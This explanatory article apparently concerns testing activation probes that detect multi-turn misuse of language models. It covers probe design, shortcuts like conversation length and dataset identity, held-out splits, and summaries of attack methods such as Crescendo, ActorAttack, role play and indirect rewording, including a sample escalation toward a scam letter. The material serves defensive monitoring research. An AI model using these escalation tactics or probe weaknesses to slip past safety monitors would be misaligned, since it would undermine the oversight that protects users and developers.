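# Testing multi-turn misuse probes on attack tactics and data sources they were not trained on

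## What is a multi-turn misuse probe, and what would show that it detects intent?

A multi-turn misuse probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state during a conversation to estimate whether the user is working towards something harmful over several messages. Developers use probes as a first filter because they add little computation, since the model already computes its internal state to answer. A conversation with a high score goes to a slower check, often a second language model, or sets off some other safeguard. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes against cyber misuse and put them into the public versions of Gemini, Google's language model. The best probes performed about as well as a full language model given the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

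Such a probe may do well on a test because it responds to the user's intent, or because it responds to surface features that the test attacks share with the attacks in its training data.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer of the network produces an activation, a long list of numbers that depends on that token and all the text before it. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, probed four open models whose activations have between 5,120 and 8,192 numbers per token.

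To follow a conversation, Kulkarni gives the model everything up to and including the user's latest message and takes the last token's activation at a middle or later layer. This activation is a list of numbers that depends on the whole conversation so far. Repeating the step after each user message gives one activation per turn. The choice of token makes some difference. Earlier work on single prompts had linked the last token of the user's message to how harmful the request is, and the marker that closes the turn to whether the model will refuse, so Husieva and Alvarez (2026) recorded both in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*.

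The simplest probe is a logistic regression. Write x for the activation at the end of a turn. The probe has one weight for each number in x, collected in a list w, and a single constant b. Its score is

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w · x is the sum of each number in the activation multiplied by its weight. The function σ converts w · x + b to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1.5. The weighted sum is 2.5, adding b gives 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73.

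Training sets w and b from examples labelled 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless case. It looks for the values that minimize the total penalty, where an attack with score p adds −log p and a harmless example with score p adds −log(1 − p), so a confident mistake adds a large penalty. Any feature of the activations that separates the attacks from the harmless examples will lower the total, whether or not it reflects intent.

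Many probes are more elaborate. Some score every token and then combine the scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the usual ways to do this, including taking the mean, the maximum or the last token's score. Kulkarni's main probe is a set of decision trees that takes as input the activation and five measures of how far it has moved between turns. *NeuroFilter* (2026), on privacy in AI agents, also uses the change between turns, on the grounds that a probe built for single prompts can miss a conversation that drifts towards a violation through messages that look innocent individually.

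### From turn scores to a verdict on the conversation

A probe that runs after every user message produces a series of scores, so it needs a rule for when to flag the conversation. Kulkarni flags a conversation if any turn scores above 0.5. A conversation with scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.85 is flagged at its fourth turn. Under this rule, the conversation's score is its highest turn score.

The rule makes false alarms more likely in longer conversations. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.99^10). The true figure is usually lower because errors within a conversation tend to be correlated, but the threshold should still be set using whole conversations rather than single turns. Averaging the scores across turns avoids this problem, but it can miss a harmful request that follows nine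 ordinary questions, because one turn barely changes the mean.

Labels must be chosen with the same care. An attack that starts with ordinary questions contains harmless turns, and a training set can either label each turn separately or give every turn the label of the whole conversation. In Kulkarni's experiments, the probe flagged 50–59% of harmless conversations when trained on whole-conversation labels, and 0.5–2% when each turn had its own label (benign, steering towards harm, or openly adversarial). This is probably because whole-conversation labels teach the probe to treat ordinary opening questions as attacks.

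### What a multi-turn attack looks like

Suppose a user wants a letter that cheats pensioners out of their savings. The model would probably refuse a direct request, so the user first asks how charities thank their donors, then why some appeals raise more money than others. In the third message, the user asks for a sample appeal from a made-up charity. In the fourth, the user asks the model to rework the letter so that elderly readers pay today without calling their family first.

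Up to the third message, this could be a fundraiser at work. A model's activations depend only on the text, so if an honest fundraiser and a fraudster type the same three messages and get the same replies, the activations are identical and no probe can tell the two people apart. "Intent" therefore has to mean the goal that the conversation reveals, and the early turns of an attack may reveal very little of it. This fits Husieva and Alvarez's measurements in three open models, where harmful and benign conversations were harder to separate in the early turns than in the middle and late ones.

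Researchers have automated attacks of this kind, and three methods often appear in work on probes. Crescendo (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*) opens with a harmless general question and escalates in small steps, building on the model's own replies. ActorAttack (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024, *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*) looks for people, books and other things connected with the harmful goal and approaches the goal through questions about them. In *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), several cooperating AI agents plan a conversation, carry it out and revise it when the replies get less useful.

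A *tactic* is the method an attacker uses to lead the model to a harmful answer, such as gradual escalation, role play, or approaching the topic through related people. The *attacker model* is the language model that writes the user's side of a synthetic attack. The *target model* is the model under attack, whose activations the probe reads. Husieva and Alvarez ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against three target models with the same attacker model, GPT-4o, so the tactic varied in their data while the attacker model stayed the same. For Kulkarni's synthetic data, however, Qwen3-235B wrote both the user's and the assistant's lines, and the target models only processed the finished transcripts.

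A *source* is the dataset or collection process that conversations come from. Kulkarni used three: the synthetic conversations, a large collection of real chats with language models (LMSYS-Chat-1M), and a benchmark of multi-turn attacks (SafeDialBench). Besides tactics, sources differ in conversation length, topics, the way people type, and the rule for labelling a turn as harmful.

### Detection rate, false positive rate and AUROC

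Suppose a probe scores four attacks at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless conversations at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with the threshold at 0.5.

- The detection rate is the share of attacks that the probe flags. Three of the four attacks score above 0.5, so it is 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the probe flags. One of five does, so it is 20%.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless example. There are 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, and the attack has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Chance gives 0.5.

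Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the detection rate to 50% and the false positive rate to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.85 because it depends on the order of the scores, not on the threshold.

A deployed probe needs a low false positive rate because attacks are rare. If 1,000 of a million conversations are attacks, a probe with 90% detection and a 1% false positive rate catches 900 attacks and raises 9,990 false alarms, about eleven for every attack it catches. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing their thresholds.

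### What "detects intent" predicts

If a probe detects intent, its score should stay high when an attacker pursues the same goal in a new form. For example, the fraudster might ask for the same letter as a prop in a play about a con man. A held-out test checks this by leaving a whole tactic, attacker model or data source out of training and then testing the probe on it.

The score should also fall when a conversation has the same form as an attack but no harmful goal. For example, the first three messages could still be about charity appeals, while the fourth asks for the letter in large print for readers with poor eyesight. This is a matched negative, a harmless example that shares an attack's topic, format, length or position but lacks its harmful request.

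*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested the prediction about new forms on single-turn requests. The study worded each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from blunt to indirect, and language-model judges and human annotators checked that the intent had not changed. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts, a linear probe on the target model flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 43% of the indirect ones. Its AUROC fell less, from 1.00 to 0.91, because AUROC counts every pair of attack and harmless example equally. The 1% threshold depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores, and many indirect requests scored lower than those prompts.

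Indirect wording does not necessarily make a request less harmful, so a lower score can be a mistake. Karne looked at 344 requests that the target model refused in blunt form and answered in a softer one. For 297 of them, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they judged it against the original request. Most of these requests therefore stayed harmful after rewording, and this probe's score depended on how openly a request stated its aim. The experiment changed only the wording within one message, though, and a new multi-turn tactic changes much more.

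The need for the opposite check comes from ordinary users. Experts in dangerous fields use the same vocabulary as people with harmful requests, as *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) points out for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. A probe that reacts to the vocabulary will catch attacks and flag chemists too. Several kinds of matched example exist:

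- *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) pairs single requests with nearly the same wording, such as help with embezzling an employer's funds and help with handling them honestly.
- Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, work on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. They compare each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the hidden instruction, and with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting.
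- Kramár and colleagues use synthetic multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity that develop like attacks and never turn malicious.

The Gemini results show why a detection rate means little without such examples. One linear probe, which took the highest value of a running average over tokens, caught about 95% of the multi-turn attacks but also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations built to resemble them. Another, which averaged over all tokens, flagged 8% of those harmless conversations but caught 37% of the attacks.

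A probe can pass either check and fail the other. A probe that fires at any mention of pensioners and money would do well on a held-out tactic if the harmless test conversations were about something else, but it would also flag the large-print letter. A probe that fires only on the closing phrases of a single attack script would not flag the letter, but it would miss the con man's play. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) combines both checks in one design, though it tests something unrelated to misuse, whether someone who shares their work wants praise or criticism. The final message is identical in both cases, only an earlier clause shows which one the person wants, and each test uses a wording of that clause that was not in the training data.

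### Why a random split checks neither prediction

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle all the examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. For example, a dataset might contain 2,000 Crescendo attacks written by one attacker model and 2,000 harmless conversations from a public chat log, with a random fifth set aside for testing. A probe could score close to 100% on this test by learning only the attacker model's prose style. The test attacks use the same tactic, attacker model and source as the training attacks, and the harmless conversations all come from the chat log, so none of them has the form of an attack without the harmful goal.

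Activations carry information about which collection a text came from. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a probe on an early layer told two harmless collections of text apart more reliably than it told harmful prompts from benign ones (AUROC 0.866 against 0.643). A larger random test split would not show whether a probe detects intent or the data source, because the extra conversations would have the same source differences as the training data.

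Leaving out a tactic or a source removes only the giveaways that differ between tactics or sources. Kale and Vishwanath point out that held-out data cannot expose a shortcut present in both training and test data, such as position in the conversation. If attacks in every source run to ten turns and harmless chats stop at four, a probe that responds to length will pass every held-out test. Detecting this shortcut requires testing the probe on harmless conversations that also run to ten turns.

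## What can a probe learn from a conversation instead of intent?

Conversation length is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the probe should detect. Training does not favor intent over shortcuts, which also include trigger words, the phrasing of instructions, the position of a turn, the writing style of the model that generated the data, and the dataset a conversation comes from.

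The most detailed demonstration uses single prompts rather than conversations. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and it used the last token's activation in the last layer. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

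Wang and colleagues then trained probes on ordinary instructions from one dataset (Alpaca) and harmful prompts from another (BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions), and tested them on three datasets not used in training. They summarise the fall in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but in their detailed results the fall was much larger on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Accuracy fell by 4–21 points on Dolly, which contains only harmless instructions, and by 56–99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests. Accuracy on the latter two datasets is the share of harmful requests detected, so the probes caught between 0% and 43% of them.

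A detection rate near zero suggests that the new harmful prompts resembled the harmless training data in some way. The similarity may be grammatical. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that classifies questions as harmful and commands as harmless would do well on the original test but miss nearly all of AdvBench.

Probing other layers did not solve the problem. In three of the models, probes on the first layer caught 23–33% of AdvBench prompts, probes on a middle layer caught 32–46%, and probes on the last layer caught 34–43%. However, when Wang and colleagues asked the same three models whether each prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. The models can therefore make the distinction that the probes missed. But asking for a verdict changes what a model computes,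 so the activations for an ordinary prompt may not contain the same judgement.

### Trigger words

Harmful requests in public datasets often mention bombs, malware or stolen cards. The harmless examples often come from general instruction sets that rarely mention these things, so a probe can separate the two by vocabulary.

To test how well vocabulary alone separates harmful from harmless prompts, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which compares how often each word or short phrase occurs in the two kinds of training prompt. Without access to a language model, it was 84–100% accurate on familiar datasets, and mostly above 95%. Being able to predict labels from words alone is a common problem in public data. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, ran a similar word-based classifier on 14 public safety datasets and got AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. With only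 32 labels, an activation probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on seven of these datasets.

A simple test is to give the probe harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. Wang and colleagues used the safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. Their probes flagged 40–80% of these prompts.

Wu and Wei removed most of the vocabulary difference from their own data by writing *minimal pairs*, two examples that are identical except for the words that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful request is about which home printer makes passable "twenty pound notes", and the harmless request has "stage money" in place of those words. A writer may still give away the label by repeatedly using the same word to make requests harmless, so Wu and Wei tracked words that kept appearing under only one label, such as "never", and used them under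 the other label in later pairs.

In a gradual attack such as Crescendo, trigger words may be missing from most of the conversation, so a probe that relies on them would tend to flag the attack late, if at all.

### Instruction patterns

A probe can also learn to predict the label from the form of a request. Harmful datasets often repeat a few sentence patterns, such as "how to make" or "write a guide for", and a probe can rely on these patterns without using the harmful object that follows them.

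Wang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The new prompts were harmless, so a probe that detects harm should not have flagged them. The probes still flagged 63–92% of them across four harmful datasets, three models and two harmless training sets.

GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, changing their sentence patterns but not their meaning. Most of the false alarms disappeared, as the accuracies below show.

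| Target model | Dataset | Original prompts | Harmful words replaced | Replaced, then rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

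This is good evidence that the probes reacted to form, but it is less clear which part of it. GPT-4o was told to choose substitutes that sound or look like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of the rewritten prompts are odd English. Rephrasing also replaced more of the original author's wording with GPT-4o's, which may have changed the writing style along with the sentence patterns.

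A probe may learn the patterns of multi-turn attacks instead of the intent behind them. An attacker may set up a role, ask the model to expand its last answer, or ask for the same text "but more specific". One way to test whether the probe has learned such patterns is to run the attack software with a harmless goal. If a Crescendo-style conversation that escalates towards a sourdough recipe gets a high score, the probe is probably responding to the escalation.

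### Conversation length

Automated attacks usually have a stopping rule, which can link a conversation's length to its label. In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) used one attacker model to run 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four target models, and tried to predict which attacks would succeed. Each attack stopped when a judge model declared it successful, or after eight turns if it failed. Failed attacks therefore always lasted eight turns, while successful ones lasted 3.3 on average.

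Ozmen and Majumdar's classifiers used text embeddings rather than activations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and they computed one for each message using either weighted word counts or a separate embedding model. They treated the conversation as a path through these embeddings and measured the path's shape, such as its total length and how directly it went from start to end.

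The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991 with or without the number of turns as an input. Without it, they relied on total path length, which grows with every message. The same could happen with a probe that tracks how far activations move during a conversation, because any measure that adds up movement over the turns also increases with the number of turns.

To remove length as a confound, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the attacks that lasted at least six turns and cut them all to the first six. The AUROC fell to 0.65–0.70. They estimate that length accounted for about 95% of the original separation between successes and failures, measured on a squared scale and under simplifying assumptions about how the features are distributed. Some signal was present early in the conversation, as the first two turns alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

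The equal-length comparison also kept only the successful attacks that lasted long enough, about 640 of roughly 5,240, so the remaining result concerns slow successes, not typical ones. Success rates also ranged from 48% to 81% across the target models, and the classifiers saw the targets' replies. Part of the remaining signal could therefore come from recognising which model was replying. More importantly, every conversation in the study was an attack, so an AUROC of 0.70 for predicting success is weak evidence of how well the same features would separate attacks from harmless conversations.

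For any multi-turn probe, a classifier given only the number of turns can show whether length predicts the label. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equalizing conversation lengths, and treating the difference as a measure of how serious the problem is.

### Turn position

When each turn has its own label, a turn's position can predict its label even if all conversations are the same length. In an attack that escalates, the harmful turns come near the end, so a probe can score well by telling late turns from early ones.

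Suppose a dataset has 100 attacks of five turns each, with the last two turns labelled harmful, and 100 harmless conversations of the same length. A rule that flags the fourth and fifth turns of every conversation detects all 200 harmful turns. It also flags 200 of the 800 harmless turns, a false positive rate of 25%. Without the harmless conversations, the only harmless examples would be the early turns of attacks, and the rule would make no mistakes.

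Research on prompt injection has found an extreme form of this shortcut. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examined probes for AI agents that operate a computer, with malicious instructions hidden in either web page text or tool output. A classifier with four inputs reached an AUROC of 1.000 in both cases, at least as high as a probe with 107,520 inputs. The four inputs were the current step, the number of steps in the run, the prompt length, and the change in that length from a clean step. Kale and Vishwanath found a nearly as strong effect in text-only agents, where position and length reached AUROCs of 0.91–0.98.

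A fairer comparison keeps the position fixed and changes only the content. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* compared each malicious injection with harmless text inserted in the same run. The probe's AUROC dropped to about 0.36, meaning it usually scored the harmless text higher. A misuse probe could be tested the same way by comparing harmful and harmless turns with the same turn number.

### The writing style of the model that generated the data

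When an attacker model writes every attack and real users write the harmless conversations, a probe can learn to predict the label from the model's writing style. The model may write complete sentences, avoid typing mistakes and open its messages in the same few ways, while real users write more unevenly. A probe that relies on these differences might miss the same attack when a person writes it in a hurry.

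This shortcut seems to have had less direct study than words or length. Two checks are possible with ordinary tools:

- Ask the attacker model to write harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks. If the probe flags many more of these than of comparable human conversations, style is a likely cause.
- Ask it to rewrite real harmless chats without changing what the user wants. The goal stays the same, so a clear rise in the scores points to style, provided that the rewriting has not added or removed any relevant content.

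A safer design uses the same writer for both classes. In Wu and Wei's data on harmful requests, Claude writes both the harmful request and its harmless counterpart, so a probe cannot infer the label from who wrote the text. The two could still differ in tone, because a model may phrase harmful requests more cautiously.

The assistant's replies can also mislead a probe. If the target model refuses during attacks and answers normally elsewhere, the probe can learn to recognise refusals in the conversation history instead of intent. Wu and Wei avoid this in their jailbreak and prompt-injection data by ending every example, harmful or harmless, with the same refusal. Replies in a real multi-turn dataset have to vary, but the harmless conversations can include some refusals, such as those where a model wrongly turns down a legitimate request.

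### Dataset identity

Even when attacks and harmless conversations match in length and style, a probe may recognise which dataset a conversation came from by its formatting, its language or the way the dataset's creators filtered the text. The dataset predicts the label whenever attacks and harmless conversations come mostly from different datasets.

Attack software can leave traces in a conversation that a probe could learn instead of intent. In Ozmen and Majumdar's attacks, after a refusal, the software could delete the last exchange and try again with different wording, up to twice per attack. The data included only the final version of each conversation, so it probably contains fewer refusals than a log of a person making the same attempts.

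A simple way to check for this shortcut is to have a probe trained to detect harm score two harmless collections. If the probe responded only to harm, neither collection should score consistently higher, and the AUROC between them should be about 0.5. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* ran this check with single prompts. Like the early-layer probe, a middle-layer probe separated the two collections, with an AUROC of 0.792.

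The middle-layer probe also responded to harm, with an AUROC of 0.933 for separating harmful from harmless prompts within a single benchmark. Its score seems to have mixed harm with features of the collection. If all the attacks in a test came from the higher-scoring collection, some of the apparent detection would come from that difference. The two collections may also differ in how close their topics are to harmful ones, so the 0.792 may not be due only to formatting or origin. A more direct check is to train a separate classifier to identify the dataset from the activations.

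### What a model-free baseline can and cannot prove

A model-free baseline is a classifier that uses simple properties of the text, such as word counts, length or position, and never sees the target model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a practical way to build one for single prompts. The baseline uses the same kind of classifier and the same folds as the probe, with one of four inputs:

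- single words;
- single words and pairs of adjacent words;
- sequences of three to five characters inside words;
- the number of characters in the prompt.

For the word inputs, the study gives more weight to words that are rare across prompts. It reports the strongest of the four baselines, which used character sequences. A baseline for conversations should also include the total number of turns and the turn number. Running it separately on the user's and the assistant's text helps, because a high score from the assistant's text alone may mean that refusals reveal the label.

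A baseline that never reads the request can show that a test is too easy. If turn number and length alone give an AUROC of 0.98, a probe's 0.99 on the same test is not evidence that it detects intent. The baseline can show this even if it would be useless in deployment. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, one of the baseline's four inputs requires comparison with a clean step from the same run, which a live monitor may not have, but the baseline still shows that the test is flawed.

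Matching scores do not prove that a probe uses the same shortcut as another classifier, because the two can give the same answers for different reasons. Naive Bayes did well on Wang and colleagues' prompts, but that result alone did not show what their probes had learned. The word-replacement experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the prompts and measured how the probes' classifications changed.

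A high word-count score can also reflect real evidence of harm. In the letter to pensioners, the words about paying today without calling family help make the request fraudulent. They become a shortcut only when the probe reacts to them regardless of what the user asks for.

When a word-count baseline scores lower than a probe, the gap doesn't measure how much of the probe's score comes from intent. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained a word-count baseline that reached AUROCs of 0.90–0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking. For sentiment, whether a text is positive or negative, the baseline reached 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that used activations. The paper attributes this gap to meaning that depends on how words combine, as in "not bad". In a misuse dataset, a gap of the same size could come from writing style or sentence structure, which activations can carry and word counts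 largely miss.

A baseline trained on too little data can make a dataset look harder than it is. The same study's toxicity baseline scored 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.836 with 500.

Length and position can be ruled out as explanations for a probe's score more firmly than wording can, because they take few values. If attacks and harmless examples in the test have the same distribution of turn numbers and lengths, those two features cannot raise the probe's score, whatever it learned in training. Chance performance by a classifier that uses only counts of individual words rules out much less, because the probe could still be using word order, tone or the structure of the conversation.

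## How do you build splits that hold out a tactic, an attacker model or a source?

A test designer can control for conversation length and turn number by choosing test examples that match on both. Holding out a tactic, attacker model or source takes more work, because the designer has to remove every conversation that involves it from the training data. The designer also has to remove variants of the test conversations, such as the same harmful request made by a different method.

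### The procedure

The work starts with a table that has one row per conversation and a column for each of these labels:

- Goal: what the user is trying to get. The label should be specific, so "a letter that cheats pensioners" rather than "fraud".
- Seed: the material the conversation grew out of, such as an opening message, an outline, a template or a real chat that a model rewrote.
- Tactic.
- Attacker model, or the person who wrote the user's side.
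- Target model, and the model that wrote the assistant's replies if that was a different one.
- Source.

In ready-made transcripts, the model that wrote the replies is usually not the target model. Vicuna-13B, an older open model, wrote the replies in 47% of the real chats that Kulkarni used, but the probes read the activations of newer Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Llama models.

The tactic label should describe what the conversation contains, not which attack software produced it. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) ran Crescendo on 200 harmful goals, but 51 runs crashed, leaving only the original harmful request stored as a single message. Their detector, which is not a probe, computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make a compliant reply more likely, and checks whether that change points in the direction typical of harmful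 prompts. It did no better than chance on the 149 successful Crescendo attacks (AUROC 0.50), and adding the 51 blunt requests raised the AUROC to 0.59. Sheta and colleagues therefore based their conclusions on the 149 attacks.

The next step is to group conversations that share a goal, a seed or long stretches of text into blocks, and to keep each block on one side of the split. Links can be indirect. If A and B share a goal, and B and C share a seed, all three belong in one block. The turns of a conversation also stay together, because splitting by turn would put most of the same text on both sides. So do repeated attempts at one attack, and the results of running one transcript through several target models.

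The whole procedure looks like this:

```
label every conversation (goal, seed, tactic, attacker, target, source)
join conversations that share a goal, a seed or near-identical text into blocks
divide the blocks into K parts
choose the factor F to hold out: tactic, attacker or source

for each value v of F:
    for each part P:
        train    = conversations outside P, except those with F = v
        new      = attacks in P with F = v
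        familiar = attacks in P with other values of F
        harmless = harmless conversations in P
        settings = layer, probe type and threshold that do best
                   when this same procedure runs inside train
        probe    = fit a probe on train with settings
        record the probe's scores on new, familiar and harmless
```

The test attacks that use familiar tactics measure how well the probe detects attacks with new goals. Their score cannot serve as the reference for the held-out tactic, because they are different conversations from the ones that use it. The reference score has to come from a second probe that was trained on the held-out tactic and is tested on the same conversations as the first probe.

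The probe's layer and other settings have to be chosen using only the training data. Layers differ in what they encode, and a designer who tries twenty and keeps the one with the best held-out score has used the test data to choose, which is an easy mistake to make. The inner split, which divides the training data to compare layers, also has to leave out a tactic. A random inner split would favor the layer that best recognises familiar tactics, which may be a poor layer for new ones. Any scaling of the activations or selection of features also has to use only the training data.

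Thresholds also need to be set on data kept separate from the test data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen ready-made prompt injection detectors and set each detector's 1% threshold on the same harmless examples used in the test. Liu acknowledges that this favors the detectors, because anyone deploying one has to pick its threshold in advance.

It helps to count how often each tactic occurs with each attacker model, target model and source before choosing which factor to hold out. If GPT-4o wrote all the Crescendo attacks and Qwen wrote everything else, holding out Crescendo also holds out GPT-4o, so you can't tell which of the two caused a drop in the probe's performance.

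### An example with 600 attacks

For example, a dataset with one attack for every combination of 50 harmful goals, 6 tactics and 2 attacker models has 50 × 6 × 2 = 600 attacks, 12 for each goal.

A probe can do well on a random 80/20 split by memorizing which topics were harmful in training. The split puts 480 attacks in training and 120 in the test. Each test attack shares its goal with 11 others. At least one of these is almost certainly in training, and on average almost nine are. There is also an 80% chance that training contains the attack with the same goal and tactic but a different attacker model.

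Now hold out one tactic and ten goals:

| | Five familiar tactics | Held-out tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 40 training goals | 400 attacks, used for training | 80 attacks, unused |
| 10 test goals | 100 attacks, used for testing | 20 attacks, used for testing |

Splitting by both tactic and goal leaves 80 attacks unused. They can't go into training because they use the held-out tactic, and they don't belong in the test set because their goals appear in the training data.

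Holding out one attacker model as well leaves 40 × 5 × 1 = 200 attacks for training and 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 in which the goal, the tactic and the attacker model are all new. Of the other 110 attacks on the test goals, only the goal is new in 50, the goal and the attacker model are new in 50, and the goal and the tactic are new in 10. Comparing these groups can show which change lowers the probe's performance most.

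Ten attacks make a very small test set, since each one moves the detection rate by ten percentage points. Rotating which tactic and goals are held out partly makes up for this. With six tactics and five groups of ten goals, there are 30 folds, and each of the 600 attacks is tested exactly once as an attack by a new tactic. Rotating the attacker models too gives 60 folds. The extra folds add little computation, because the slow step is running the target model, and that happens only once. Kulkarni stores the activations, then trains and tests probes on an ordinary processor in under two minutes.

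The inner rounds follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. From the 400 training attacks, the designer could hold out one of the five remaining tactics and eight of the 40 goals. This leaves 32 × 4 × 2 = 256 attacks to train on and 8 × 1 × 2 = 16 to compare layers with. Sixteen attacks are too few to tell reliably which of two good layers is better, so the inner rounds should also rotate which tactic and goals are held out, and a designer with this little data should compare only a few settings.

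### Goals and texts that recur without a label

In the example, the designer knows every goal. Public data is less tidy, and goals recur within datasets and between them.

A random split of the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset, the largest public set of human multi-turn attacks in work on probes and related detectors, would very often put two attacks with the same goal on opposite sides. The dataset comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). In that study, professional red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, tried to get 240 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench past four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. They succeeded on 52% to 88% of the requests, depending on the defense, which works out at about 685 successful attacks, or nearly three for each request. The published dataset, with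 sensitive material removed, has 537 conversations and 2,912 user messages.

HarmBench also supplied the 200 goals for the Crescendo attacks that Sheta and colleagues ran. Training on those attacks and testing on Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks holds out the source, but many of the test goals probably still appear in the training data. You therefore still need goal labels when you hold out a source.

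Some repetition can't be detected from the labels. *Near-duplicate leakage* occurs when the test contains texts that are almost the same as training texts, such as when someone rewords a conversation or fills one template with different details. Liu checked for it between the published training data of PIGuard, a text classifier for prompt injection, and test data from BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and code. Liu made spacing and capitalization uniform, then searched the training data for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of each harmless BIPIA text.

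The search found 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and none of the 75 in its test half, so the test half was clean by the usual standard. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the test-half attacks and 97.9% when the training-half attacks were included, but only 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Liu's explanation is that the same generator produced both halves of BIPIA and inserted its attacks into the same kinds of text.

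Another of Liu's comparisons supports this. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from a third benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the output of an agent's tools. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs whose instruction was in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. The small difference means little because only nine instructions were absent from the training data, but there is no sign that training on an instruction as a short prompt helped PIGuard catch it inside tool output.

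These results come from a text classifier for prompt injection, and a probe on conversations might behave differently. They still give a reason not to rely on removing duplicates. Two conversations from the same attack software can share a structure and tone without sharing a sentence, so the only way to keep that similarity out of training is to leave out everything the software produced.

The search is still necessary, but exact matching gives only a lower limit on the overlap, as Liu notes. A designer can also count the short word sequences that two conversations share, or compare their embeddings, and then read the closest pairs. The multi-turn attack benchmark SafeDialBench has 2,037 dialogues in English and 2,016 in Chinese. If any of them tell the same story in both languages, a search for shared words will miss the overlap, but comparing goal labels will find it.

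People reuse material too. One of Li and colleagues' red teamers reported putting the same stylized input into many submissions, and another used a trick called "Opposite Day" wherever possible. Such habits link conversations about unrelated goals. If joining all the linked conversations would make a block too large for the test set, it is better to treat the template or the person as a factor to hold out. The metadata Li and colleagues describe covers the main tactic, the time taken, the model's temperature setting and the red teamer's comments, so a designer may have to read the submissions to find these habits.

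### What counts as a tactic

Goals can be hard to label consistently, and tactics are even harder because researchers do not agree on a list of them. The two main public datasets that label tactics each use seven, but their lists are quite different.

In Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025), *SafeDialBench*, the seven strategies are:

- scene construct, which invents a protective or beneficial situation to hide the aim;
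- purpose reverse, which uses logical inversion, such as asking for the opposite of what the user wants;
- role play;
- topic change, a gradual move from harmless to harmful content;
- reference attack, which replaces the harmful subject with neutral descriptions and pronouns;
- fallacy attack, which argues from false premises;
- probing question, which raises sensitive topics step by step.

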